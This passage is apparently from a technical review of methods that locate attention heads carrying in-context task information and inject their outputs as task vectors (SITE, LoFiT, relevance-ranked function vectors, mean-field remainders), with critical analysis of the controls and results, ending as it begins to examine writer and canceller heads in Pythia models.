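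Yang and colleagues also found that later layers transform the effect of an added vector mostly linearly. The model rotates vectors added early towards directions that favour the relevant answers, and mainly rescales those added late. If later layers redirect vectors in this way, several different vectors might lead to the same answer. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that a fitted combination of heads matches the one the model forms from real examples.

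The regression results are stronger evidence than the text results that the head outputs matter, because 96 shared weights can't encode a new function's coefficients. On text, each task has its own 448 weights, and fitting them might produce a useful vector even if the mean outputs carry little information about the task. Replacing the means with random vectors and refitting the weights would test this, and the evidence on soft head selection includes a control of this kind.

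## Soft head selection: a fitted value between 0 and 1 for every head

Park and Rhee (2025), in *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*, also fit a number to every head by gradient descent, but they keep it between 0 and 1 and start every head at the same value. Their method, SITE, is the interpolation attributed earlier to Park and colleagues. The later version of the work, by Park and colleagues, adds harder benchmarks and more controls, including the random-vector test missing from the work on learnable task vectors.

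### From fifty prompts to one injection

SITE has three stages. In the first, the researchers compute the mean output tⱼ of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B from 50 prompts with ten examples each.

The second stage fits the values. Each head has a logit θⱼ, which the sigmoid function turns into a value αⱼ between 0 and 1. Every θⱼ starts at 0, so every αⱼ starts at 0.5. At each of 400 steps, the model processes a query with no examples, and every head's output at the last token becomes (1 − αⱼ)oⱼ + αⱼtⱼ. Adam then adjusts the θⱼ to make the right answer more probable, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Every 50 steps, the researchers measure the loss on up to 100 held-out queries, and at the end they keep the θⱼ with the lowest loss.

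In the third stage, the model receives a new query, and the method applies the same interpolation once, at the last token of the prompt. It does not repeat this while the model generates its answer. A transformer normally stores the keys and values of earlier positions, so later tokens in the answer can still attend to the altered position.

SITE can use up to 500 labelled examples to compute the means and 400 more for the fit, whereas the prompts it is compared with contain only ten. Far fewer seem to be enough for the means, since average accuracy fell only from 90.0 to 88.7 per cent when they were computed from one ten-example prompt instead of 50. Park and Rhee conclude that the method works because it finds good values for the heads, rather than because it pools many examples.

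### A gradient without sampled masks

The REINFORCE mask search has to discover whether replacing a head helps by drawing random masks and comparing their losses. SITE replaces every head partially at once, so the loss changes smoothly with each value and ordinary backpropagation works. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's attention output at the last token, then

∂L/∂θⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) × g · Wⱼ(tⱼ − oⱼ)

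This closely resembles the gradient that REINFORCE estimates, which is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) times the difference in average loss between replacing the head and keeping it. SITE uses a slope instead of that difference. One backward pass computes the slope exactly for all 1,024 heads on the current query, so only the choice of query adds noise.

In the earlier two-head example, the projected differences between mean and current output were (1, 0) and (0, −2). Suppose g = (−0.4, 0.1). The dot products of g with these differences give slopes of −0.4 and −0.2, and multiplying by 0.5 × 0.5 gives gradients of −0.1 and −0.05. Both gradients are negative, so both α's should rise. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the first step raises both θ's by about the learning rate, 0.2, and both α's go from 0.5 to 0.55.

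Starting at 0.5 also helps with heads that work only as a group. In the search on images, a sampled mask rarely contained every head in a group of five. In soft head selection, all five are half replaced from the first step, so each can get a useful gradient as long as a partial injection has some effect. However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a head might help when its value rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and still do harm at 1.

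### Accuracy on 57 tasks

The researchers reran earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the 57 tasks that Todd and colleagues released. In 29 of these tasks, the model must produce an answer that isn't in the query, such as a translation. In the other 28, it picks the answer out of the query, such as the only animal in a list of words.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 9.9% |
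| Function vector | 33.2% |
| REINFORCE mask | 73.2% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 76.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 86.8% |
| SITE | 90.0% |

The function-vector score is a poor measure of what function vectors can do. The researchers used settings made for Llama 2 7B because it has the same numbers of layers and heads as the model being tested, but Da Silva and colleagues had found that function vectors depend heavily on such settings. In one version of the results, the function vector scored exactly zero on nine tasks, including naming an athlete's sport, on which the mask reached 94.0 per cent using outputs from the same kind of prompt.

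The test of the mask was fairer. Its means came from 50 prompts of ten examples each, as SITE's did, and its search ran for 100 rounds. The researchers then drew ten sets of heads from the learned probabilities and kept the set that performed best on held-out queries, so one unlucky draw could not decide the result.

SITE's lead over ordinary prompting comes from an uneven set of tasks:

| Task | Ten examples | SITE |
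|---|---|---|
| The capital letter that follows a word's first letter ("microphone" → N) | 5.5% | 99.2% |
| A word's last letter, as a capital | 20.9% | 94.0% |
| The number of letters in a word | 33.7% | 83.0% |
| The middle word of five | 33.5% | 91.4% |
| The alphabetically first word of five | 21.1% | 89.7% |
| English to German | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 72.4% | 63.5% |

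SITE beat the ten-example prompt on all 28 tasks that pick an answer from the query. On the other 29 tasks, its average gain was about 12 points, but all of that gain came from five tasks about the letters in a word. On the remaining 24, the average gain was about zero, and SITE did worse than the prompt on ten of them.

It is unclear where the task information behind the largest gains comes from. With ten examples, the model is about as accurate as random guessing (20 per cent) at picking which of five words comes first alphabetically, and SITE's means are averages over prompts of this kind. Either the heads represent the task and the model fails to act on it, or the fitting adds something that the examples did not convey.

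The researchers tested ordinary prompting on six tasks with up to 100 examples in the prompt. It caught up with SITE on classifying news, matching musicians to instruments, and finding organizations in a sentence, but improved little on last letters, middle words, and alphabetical order.

### Harder benchmarks, other models and running time

SITE outperformed ten-example prompting on all 12 models in the study, which range from 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the same learning rate and number of steps for each. The gains were between about 10 and 14 points, and SITE's average ranged from 82 per cent on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 93 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B. The weakness on translation was worse in some of the other models. In Qwen3 8B, English-to-German accuracy fell from 73.3 per cent with ten examples to 57.5 per cent with SITE.

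The later version adds three harder benchmarks: ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another), MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and BBH (reasoning problems). SITE beat LoRA on ANLI but did slightly worse on the other two.

LoRA is a more informative comparison for SITE than the ten-example prompt, because it also learns from many labelled queries. LoRA trained 3.4 million parameters, while SITE trained 1,024. On the news task, preparing SITE took 5.3 minutes, including computing the means, and training LoRA took 6.2. Answering 1,000 queries took 16.7 minutes with SITE and 16.5 with LoRA. Compared with LoRA, SITE saves a great deal of storage per task but almost no time. Compared with prompting, it saves time on every query, because the model doesn't have to process the examples.

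### Nearly binary values

After fitting, 80 to 90 per cent of the values lie close to 0 or 1, and about half of the 1,024 heads have high values. Fully replacing only the heads with high values gave 88.9 per cent accuracy. Replacing only those with low values gave 3.7 per cent, which is less than the unmodified model gets with no examples.

The 88.9 per cent also explains SITE's lead over the REINFORCE mask. With its values rounded, SITE is a hard selection too, and it still leads the mask by 15.7 points. The graded values add only 1.1 points, so fitting soft values helps mainly as a better way to search for a hard selection.

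Park and Rhee give two reasons for the split: the sigmoid flattens out at both ends, and heads that consistently help or hurt are pushed in one direction. But the optimizer could produce much of the split even if heads had no consistent effect. Adam rescales gradients, so a head with tiny gradients takes steps nearly as large as those of an important head. If a head's gradient had a random sign at every step, 400 steps of about 0.2 would typically move θ 0.2 × √400 = 4 from its start, and a θ of 4 corresponds to a value of 0.98. The steps shrink as θ moves away from 0, so the real drift would be smaller, but it could still leave many irrelevant heads near 0 or 1.

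Random drift would also raise the values of about half of those heads. SITE has no penalty that favours low values, so nothing pushes the value of a head that makes no difference towards 0. The number of heads with high values is therefore a poor guide to how many the task needs.

The gap between 88.9 and 3.7 per cent rules out the whole split being noise. It doesn't show that each high head matters, because a modest number of important heads in each half could produce it. For example, the low heads may include some that read the query, and replacing those would erase the word the model has to translate. Replacing a random half of the heads would be a more neutral comparison than replacing the low half.

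### One third of the layers at a time

Restricting both the fit and the injection to part of the network gives some idea of where the useful heads are:

| Layers with fitted values | Average accuracy on the 57 tasks |
|---|---|
| First third (0–9) | 81.5% |
| Middle third (10–20) | 84.9% |
| Last third (21–31) | 44.4% |
| All | 90.0% |

The first third and the second third are each enough to beat the ten-example prompt. The useful signals must overlap a good deal, since removing any one third leaves at least one other that can produce most of the effect. A high value in the full fit therefore doesn't mean that the model needs that head.

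The last third of the layers does much worse, as the function-vector experiments suggest. Still, 44.4 per cent is far above the unmodified model's score, whereas Todd and colleagues found almost no effect from adding their vector so late. Fitting values for some 350 heads evidently has an effect in these layers that adding a single fixed sum doesn't.

### Moving head sets between tasks

To test whether the chosen heads are specific to a task, the researchers kept each task's means but swapped in the head values fitted on another task. In effect, this changes where the injection happens but not what is injected.

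Values fitted on one translation task work almost as well on another. English-to-German accuracy was 69.3 per cent with values fitted on German and 71.4 per cent with values fitted on French, but only 3.4 per cent with values fitted on naming people's occupations. Accuracy on the other two translation tasks fell by at most about three points when each used the other's values.

Heads chosen for one task sometimes transfer well to a dissimilar one. In Qwen3 32B, heads chosen for naming capital cities scored 90.5 per cent on picking the concrete object from three words. Heads chosen for picking the only verb from five words scored 82.5 per cent on giving a word's last letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads chosen for English-to-French translation scored 100 per cent on giving a word's first letter in lower case.

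When the task was to find the alphabetically last of five words, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.3 per cent with the values fitted for that task and 0.0 per cent with those fitted for finding the alphabetically first word. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Mixtral, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also scored 0.5 per cent or less with the opposite task's values. Other kinds of opposite tasks gave similar results. For example, accuracy was 1.0 per cent with means for finding the verb among four adjectives and values fitted for finding the adjective among two verbs.

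The researchers read such results as evidence that heads have task-specific roles. But if the values only determined where to inject and the means encoded the task, a poor choice of heads should make the model worse at the task, not make it do the opposite. A score of zero suggests the model often picks the alphabetically first word, which would mean the values themselves encode which task to do. Some unrelated head sets also score below chance, perhaps because the model then gives answers that aren't in the list. Counting which wrong words it picks would show which explanation is right.

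Another swap shows that the fit can settle on poor values. When the task was to pick the alphabetically first of three words, heads fitted on that task gave 52.9 per cent, and heads fitted on lists of five gave 86.7. The 400 steps of gradient descent on three-word lists didn't find this better set. Even within one task, a head's fitted value therefore depends on the path of training as well as on what the head does.

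The researchers also fitted a single set of values shared across all 57 tasks. They trained it for 1,000 steps, drawing a random task at each step and injecting that task's own means. Average accuracy was 75.3 per cent, far below the 90.0 per cent achieved with separate values for each task, and they conclude that task-specific sets describe the heads better.

The shared set is also the best evidence that the means carry task information. Its values are the same for every task, so only the means can indicate whether to translate a word into French or German. The 75.3 per cent is close to what the model achieves with ten examples in the prompt, so the means seem to convey roughly as much as the examples do. SITE gains the further 15 points only when it fits separate values to each task's answers.

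### Random vectors in place of the means

In the random-vector control, the researchers replaced each head's mean with a random vector and fitted the values exactly as before. The random vectors contain no information from any example.

| Injected vectors | 57 tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean head outputs | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| Random vectors | 82.9% | 40.8% | 34.4% | 50.5% |

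Random vectors do worse on every benchmark, but they still score 82.9 per cent, which is 6 points above the ten-example prompt and almost 10 above the REINFORCE mask, which used real means. They keep about nine tenths of SITE's improvement over the 9.9 per cent that the model scores with no examples, and a little under half of its improvement over the ten-example prompt. The first fraction is somewhat misleading, since much of that improvement may come from learning what kind of answer to give, which is easy to pick up from labelled queries.

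A fitted combination of random vectors can steer a model because the fitted values aren't random. Suppose that adding a certain direction to the residual stream would make the model do the task. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a single random vector is almost perpendicular to that direction, with a typical cosine similarity below 0.02. But about half of 1,024 random vectors will have a slightly positive cosine similarity with it. If the fit gives those a value of 1 and the others a value of 0, and we ignore the differences between layers, their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with the direction. The fit has then built a task vector from vectors that contain no information about the task, and about half of the heads have high values.

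Interpolation provides a second way, because it removes part of each head's current output whatever vector it adds. The researchers drew the random vectors with Xavier initialization, a standard method for setting a network's starting weights, which tends to produce small numbers. If the vectors are much shorter than real head outputs, replacing a head's output nearly switches the head off, and fitting the values amounts to choosing which heads to switch off. Repeating the test with zeros instead of random vectors would show how well switching heads off works on its own.

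The researchers reply that the random version works as a small form of fine-tuning. They compare it to BitFit, which trains only a model's bias terms, the constants it adds at various points. They say such methods bring moderate gains but fall short of more expressive ones. Since the real means do better on all four benchmarks, they conclude that both the means and the fitted values are crucial to SITE.

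This is a reasonable account of the random version, but anyone who accepts it concedes the main point, because the real version fits the same 1,024 numbers on the same answers and so can fine-tune the model in the same way. "Moderate" is also too weak a word for a result that beats ordinary few-shot prompting.

The remaining gap of about 7 points could understate or overstate how much task information the means contain. It could understate it because tuning can make up for information that the random vectors lack. The shared-values result suggests that it does, since the means alone told the tasks apart well enough to reach 75.3 per cent. The gap could overstate it because real head outputs have the lengths and directions that later layers normally receive, so means from any task might work better than random vectors. A stricter control would inject the means of a different task and refit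 the values. If English-to-French means worked for alphabetical order after refitting, the advantage of real means would have little to do with the task.

The control also affects what we can infer about heads from the fitted values. With random vectors, a high value shows only that a random direction was useful there or that silencing the head helped. With real means, the value mixes this effect with whatever the head conveys about the task. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* describes SITE as learning selection weights over vectors derived from examples, and contrasts extraction with training a vector directly on the answers, but SITE does a good deal of both.

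### Choosing heads for fine-tuning

If fine-tuning explains so much of the result, it makes sense to ask how much the choice of heads matters to a method that is openly fine-tuning. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, tested this. Their method uses no few-shot prompts and no mean outputs. It first gives each head a vector of scaling factors, Aⱼ, with one factor for each coordinate of the head's output:

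new output = (1 + Aⱼ) ⊙ oⱼ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Training adjusts the scaling factors to improve the answers, while a penalty pulls the factors towards zero. Only the heads with the longest Aⱼ are kept for the second step. This step drops the scaling factors and trains a new offset vector to add to each chosen head's output. The main comparison keeps 3 per cent of the heads, or 32 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B.

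Yin and colleagues then trained offsets on heads chosen in other ways. The tasks were answering questions that invite common misconceptions, reasoning from an invented fact, and working out family relationships. The table shows accuracy averaged over these tasks and three models.

| How the heads were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Longest scaling vectors | 73.4% |
| Best at telling right answers from wrong ones | 71.9% |
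| Longest offsets, after training offsets on every head | 69.9% |
| At random | 69.4% |

Without training, the models averaged about 38 per cent, so offsets on random heads gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement. SITE kept about the same fraction with random vectors. The first control randomizes which heads to change, and the SITE control does the same for what to put in them. Training makes up for most of the loss in both cases.

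The choice of heads still matters on some tasks. On the misconception questions, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1 per cent with the selected heads and 46.6 per cent with random ones. Using heads selected for another task lowered the score on these questions by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2 13B such heads sometimes did worse than random ones. On family relationships, random heads did slightly better than the selected ones in Llama 2 13B.

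LoFiT's selection is also fairly repeatable. Two runs with different random seeds picked approximately the same heads for a task, while the sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. Its scaling factors start very close to zero, so a long Aⱼ has to come from training, whereas a large weight in a learnable task vector does not. Scaling can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes, unlike SITE's injected vectors. Yin and colleagues suspect that scaling picks better heads than offsets do because this limit leaves less room for overfitting.

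With LoFiT, the researcher has to decide in advance how many heads to keep. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes that decision by learning a gate between 0 and 1 for each edit to a head, along with the edits. The gates resemble SITE's values, but training pushes them toward exactly zero wherever an edit isn't needed. Adding a similar pressure to SITE would make its high values more informative, because a head that made no difference would no longer get a high value by chance.

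Another way to limit the tuning is to change the target of the fit. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) collects activations from paired runs of the model and uses them to fit a correction where a layer combines its heads. The fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, and needs no backpropagation through the model. Its target is the effect of the examples on the activations rather than the probability of the right answers, which leaves much less room to teach the model something that the examples didn't.

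## Distributed function vectors: heads chosen by gradient attribution

Gradients can also rank heads without any training. Pham and colleagues run a model on a prompt, use a single backward pass to attribute its answer to individual heads, and keep the 20 heads that contributed most. They compared this ranking with AIE in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

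### Instructions in place of examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) introduced a setup whose prompts contain an instruction and no worked examples, such as "Find the antonym. Q: old A:". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they made corrupted prompts by replacing it with unrelated text, for example a sequence of tokens that the model considers about as probable as the instruction. In the best models, function vectors built from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50.

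Instructions seem to be a harder case for causal mediation than examples. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads had much smaller indirect effects with instructions, which suggests that the effect is spread over more heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. A ranking that beats AIE on instructions may therefore not beat it on few-shot prompts.

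### Passing relevance back from the answer

Pham and colleagues rank heads with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing the logit among the parts of the network that produced it. The shares in each layer add up to the same total, apart from what the bias terms absorb. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already used this method to score attention heads.

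A weighted sum is easy to divide among its inputs, since each input's relevance is its value multiplied by its gradient. If the output is 3a − 2b, with a = 2 and b = 1, then a has a relevance of 6 and b has a relevance of −2, which add up to the output of 4.

This rule fails in two parts of a transformer. The first is attention, which multiplies weights by values. If a weight of 0.4 multiplies a value of 5, the product is 2, but the rule assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4. The second is normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Doubling every input coordinate leaves the output unchanged, so the shares add up to zero and the relevance is lost.

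*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) corrects such problems by halving the shares in a product and treating the scaling factor in normalization as a constant. Each change restores the right total. Pham and colleagues implement the method in five lines of code.

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used this method to rank heads. They asked models questions with and without a passage containing the answer, and looked for heads that were much more relevant in one condition than in the other. Ablating the top 20 heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the condition and dataset, while ablating random heads had hardly any effect. Ablating 20 of the heads that read the passage reduced performance about as much as ablating 100 heads chosen by their attention weights.

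Pham and colleagues apply the idea to the words that define a task. For each instruction, they mark by hand the smallest set of words without which the task would be undefined, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". The score of head h is

ρₕ = Σⱼ max(R(Aₕⱼ), 0)

where Aₕⱼ is the attention weight that the head places on marked word j from the last token, and R(Aₕⱼ) is that weight's share of the right answer's logit. If a head's attention to two marked words has relevances of 0.5 and −0.3, its score is 0.5, because the formula ignores negative relevance.

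The score also ignores attention to every other token. Suppose an early layer copies the instruction's meaning to the colon after "A", and a later head reads it from there. That head could be essential to the task and still score zero. AIE could detect it, because patching changes the head's output regardless of where the information came from.

### What the speed-up includes

One forward and one backward pass give the relevance of every head on a prompt, whereas causal mediation needs a run per head. Pham and colleagues timed both on the same graphics card:

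| Model | Prompts per minute with AIE | Prompts per minute with relevance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.57 | 1,542 | 337 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.63 | 1,308 | 803 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.96 | 1,168 | 394 times |

Relevance is about 500 times faster than AIE on average. At these rates, ranking the heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 25 prompts for each of 47 tasks would take 12 hours with AIE and less than a minute with relevance. These times exclude marking the words in each instruction, a step that Pham and colleagues list automating as an open problem.

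We would expect a speed-up of around 340 times from the number of passes alone, because Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The rest of the difference probably comes from how efficiently the two programs use the hardware.

AIE can be fast too. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) estimates it from gradients:

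AIEⱼ ≈ average of gⱼ · (āⱼ − aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the head's output on a corrupted prompt, āⱼ is its clean mean, and gⱼ is the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to the head's output. The formula assumes that the probability changes linearly as the output moves from aⱼ to āⱼ, so it can be wrong about large changes. Like relevance, it needs only one backward pass per corrupted prompt, so the main reason to prefer relevance would have to be that it picks better heads.

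### Two rankings and two forms of injection

Pham and colleagues took the top 20 heads from each ranking, averaged over all tasks, and injected the heads' mean outputs into zero-shot prompts. They tested each set with both aggregated and distributed injection, giving four combinations for each model.

Distributed injection was more accurate than aggregated injection in all three models and with both rankings, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Ranking heads by relevance gave higher accuracy than ranking them by AIE in every model and with both forms of injection, by up to 19.4 points. These are each the largest of six differences, so the typical gain is smaller. The researchers searched for the best layer for aggregated injection, so the advantage of distributed injection doesn't come from a badly chosen layer.

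The choice of tasks may have helped relevance a little. Pham and colleagues left out three tasks about alphabetical order because they could not identify which words in the instructions defined the task. AIE doesn't need such words, so it could have ranked heads on these tasks.

The researchers also tried 40 heads per model. This is still fewer than the 128 or more that Mistral 7B needed in Da Silva and colleagues' tests, so useful heads could fall below the cut-off in either ranking.

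The accuracies probably understate how well the vectors work, because only one answer counts as correct for each query. With relevance-ranked heads and distributed injection, 41 of the model's answers on the antonym task were marked wrong. Of these, 17 were synonyms of the expected answer, such as "bad" instead of "evil", and 9 were prefixes such as "un" that could begin a valid antonym. The accuracy must have been about 89 per cent, and accepting all 26 answers would raise it to 96. Scoring the other combinations this way would presumably raise their accuracies too.

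Pham and colleagues also tested longer output by using the English–Spanish translation vectors on the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park." With AIE heads and aggregated injection, the model replied in English. With relevance-ranked heads and distributed injection, it began in English, then asked questions about the park in Spanish. It didn't translate the sentence, so the vectors seem to have conveyed the target language better than the task of translating.

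### Why the advantage disappears with separate heads for each task

In the main comparison, all tasks shared the same 20 heads. AIE-ranked heads did especially badly on capitalization and translation, where only the relevance-ranked heads gave meaningful accuracy. When Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, AIE did about as well as relevance.

They suggest that relevance is more faithful because it captures interactions between parts of the model, whereas patching tests each head in isolation. But AIE has no clear disadvantage when it ranks heads for a single task, even though it also tests them in isolation there. Averaging over tasks is more likely to be the problem.

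Averaging across tasks could hurt AIE more than relevance because AIE measures changes in probability. A small rise in the right answer's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times that rise. On corrupted few-shot prompts in Gemma 2 2B, Adler and colleagues found that the right answer had an average probability of 0.35 for antonyms and 0.04 for English–French translation. The same small rise in the logit would therefore add about six times as much probability on antonyms as on translation. Heads that matter for translation would have little influence on the average, and the shared set could easily leave them out. Relevance avoids this effect because it divides up the logit. Averaging AIE in logits would be a simple way to test this explanation.

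The two rankings pick mostly different heads, sometimes at different depths. The heads they share are all in the middle layers, where Kahardipraja and colleagues also found the heads that read instructions. Pham and colleagues conclude that mostly different sets of heads can solve the same instructions with similar accuracy. This conclusion fits the results with separate heads for each task better than the results with sets shared across tasks, where accuracy differed by up to 19.4 points.

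### Subtracting what a head does at any colon

Adler and colleagues subtract each head's usual output from its actual output and rank heads by the length of the remaining vector, which requires no gradients or patching. Their few-shot prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", so they subtract an estimate of what the head usually produces at a colon.

The estimate comes from ordinary web text. For each head, the researchers record how much attention a colon pays on average to each common token, and what vector the head passes on from that token on average. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the mean-field prediction ẑⱼ. The remainder for a task is

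rⱼ = āⱼ − ẑⱼ

where āⱼ is again the head's mean output on the task's few-shot prompts. The researchers choose the ten heads with the longest remainders. On GPT-J they used a simpler estimate, each head's average output at 241 colons in web text.

Suppose one head has a mean output of (6, 0) on antonym prompts and a usual output of (5.5, 0) at colons, while another has a mean of (1, 2) and a usual output of (1, 0). Subtracting the usual output from the mean leaves a remainder of (0.5, 0) for the first head and (0, 2) for the second. The second head ranks higher because its remainder is larger, even though its mean output is smaller.

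The remainder can still contain information unrelated to antonyms. Few-shot prompts are lists of short pairs, which are rare in ordinary text, so a head that responds to this format would have a large remainder on every task. Subtracting the head's mean output on few-shot prompts for other tasks would remove more of the effect of the format.

The table shows how often Gemma 2 2B answered zero-shot prompts correctly after the researchers injected the remainders of heads from each ranking. Each figure comes from 120 tests.

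| Task | AIE heads, aggregated | AIE heads, distributed | Longest remainders, aggregated | Longest remainders, distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 82% | 86% | 76% | 79% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 88% | 1% | 19% |
| Present to past tense | 87% | 89% | 93% | 97% |
| Country to language | 40% | 32% | 37% | 60% |
| Country to currency | 38% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 10% | 24% | 26% | 71% |

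Neither ranking is better overall. The heads with the longest remainders did much better on French with distributed injection, but failed completely on currencies and almost completely on capitals. A long remainder shows that a head behaves unusually on the task's prompts, but the unusual part may not help the model answer.

Subtraction also improved the vectors from heads chosen by AIE. With aggregated injection, using remainders instead of raw means raised accuracy from 57 to 82 per cent on antonyms and from 47 to 87 per cent on past tenses. The zero-shot prompt also ends in a colon, so the heads already produce their usual output there, and a raw mean adds it a second time. In the distributed runs, the researchers multiplied every vector by 10, which would amplify the unwanted part as much as the useful one.

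On GPT-J, the choice of ranking made almost no difference to accuracy. Whichever heads and vectors the researchers used, accuracy was 84 to 86 per cent on antonyms, 76 to 77 per cent on capitals, and 97 to 100 per cent on past tenses.

### How much the two rankings overlap

On Gemma 2 2B, the top ten heads in the remainder ranking include only two or three of the top ten by AIE. Two random sets of ten from the model's 208 heads would share about half a head on average, so the overlap is above chance but low. Random variation in the remainder ranking can't explain much of the gap, since seven to ten of its top ten heads stay the same when the researchers repeat it with different examples. The top heads by AIE are mostly in layers 12 to 15, while those with the longest remainders are mainly in layers 6 to 9.

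On GPT-J, Adler and colleagues compared their heads with the ten that Todd and colleagues published. The two sets share seven heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses. When Adler and colleagues ran causal mediation themselves on each task, they recovered seven, eight and seven of the published heads, respectively. So for antonyms, the remainder ranking agrees with the published set as well as a second run of causal mediation does.

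On Gemma, ranking heads by the length of their raw means selects five or six of the same ten heads as ranking them by their remainders after the subtraction. Adler and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is what finds the task heads, because the raw ranking scored zero on capitals at every injection strength. This is weak support, because the remainder ranking reached only 1 or 19 per cent on capitals in the main tests. On GPT-J the two rankings agree, so the subtraction made little difference to which heads were chosen.

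### Why distributed injection might help

Pham and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its knowledge and functions over many places, and that adding each head's output back where it came from reproduces this spread more accurately. Aggregated injection can pass a head's output through layers that normally come before that head.

If this were the main reason, moving an output further from its own layer should do more harm. But in Adler and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, switching from distributed to aggregated injection lowered performance by 12.5 points with the AIE heads and 13.0 with the remainder heads, even though the AIE heads lie much further from the injection layer. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two sets of heads differ in other ways too.

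The strength of the added vectors could also explain some of the gain. The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, so an added vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as a stream vector of length 50 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. Spreading the outputs over several layers therefore changes how strongly they affect the model, even if the vectors stay the same. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same function vector twice often improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues searched multipliers of up to 25 for Gemma 2 2B and up to 4 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the best strength may vary widely between models. Pham and colleagues do not describe a search for the best strength.

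Pham and colleagues' comparison may also mix two operations. Aggregated injection adds a vector to the residual stream, but they describe distributed injection as patching, which usually means overwriting a head's output. If they do overwrite it, distributed injection also removes the heads' original outputs on the zero-shot prompt, which could explain some of the gain. Adler and colleagues add the vectors in both cases, so their results show that distributed injection can help without overwriting, at least on Gemma.

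Neither experiment shows whether each output has to return to its own head. Distributed injection also acts at several layers, which alone could help. A direct test would use the same heads and layers but shuffle which output goes to which layer, tuning the strength separately for each arrangement. If the shuffled version worked as well, the benefit would come from injecting at several layers rather than from returning each output to its source.

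## Writers and cancellers: heads that work for and against the answer

Ranking heads by AIE or relevance leaves out those that make the right answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) looked for such heads among those that respond to the examples in a prompt. Wang calls heads that make the right answer more likely "writers" and those that make it less likely "cancellers". The paper measures the effect of removing each group from a model.

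### Rules about pairs of numbers

Wang tested three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. In one prompt, the rule gives A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. The labelled pairs are 3,5 (A), 1,2 (B), 4,5 (A) and 2,3 (B), and the fifth pair is 6,3, so the right answer is A.

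This rule belongs to the hierarchical family, whose other rules test whether the first number is above 3, whether the second is above 3, and whether the two are equal. Rules in the modular family test whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Four examples don't always determine the rule. The examples above also fit the rule "A if the second number is above 3", which gives B for 6,3. The two rules agree on 48 of the 64 possible pairs, so four random examples fit both about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). A head that follows the other rule would sometimes seem to oppose the right answer, even though its behavior is consistent with the examples.

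### Giving each head a sign

The measure of the model's answer is the readout,

R = log P(right label) − log P(wrong label)

which is positive when the model favours the right label. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms.

To find candidates, Wang ran 192 prompts and measured how far each head's output points in the direction that raises the right label over the wrong one. Wang then subtracted the average of this measure over prompts with shuffled labels, which leaves the part that depends on the labels. Each shortlist contains the heads for which this part was statistically significant, plus the 20 to 27 heads with the largest absolute value before the subtraction. Each shortlist had 20 to 30 heads, so at least two thirds of them met the second criterion. Wang calls them candidate function-vector heads but didn't compute their AIE, so they may not be the heads that causal mediation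 would pick.

The sign comes from 200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair have the same query, but their examples follow different rules. Wang ran the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, then ran the corrupted one again with one head's direct contribution to the output taken from the clean run. For head h and pair i,

sᵢ = R(clean) − R(corrupted)

eₕᵢ = R(patched) − R(corrupted)

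dₕ = average of eₕᵢ / sᵢ over pairs with sᵢ > 0.5

If the readout is 1.2 on the clean prompt and −0.8 on the corrupted one, the full swing is 2.0. A head has a ratio of 0.2 on that pair if patching it moves the readout from −0.8 to −0.4, and a ratio of −0.1 if patching it moves the readout to −1.0. Among heads with a statistically significant effect, those with dₕ of at least 0.05 are writers and those with dₕ of −0.05 or below are cancellers.

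In each of the six settings (three models, each with two rule families), 11 to 15 heads passed. Across all six, there are 54 writer assignments and 27 canceller assignments. Nine heads are cancellers in both rule families, so there are 18 distinct cancellers.

### Removing each group

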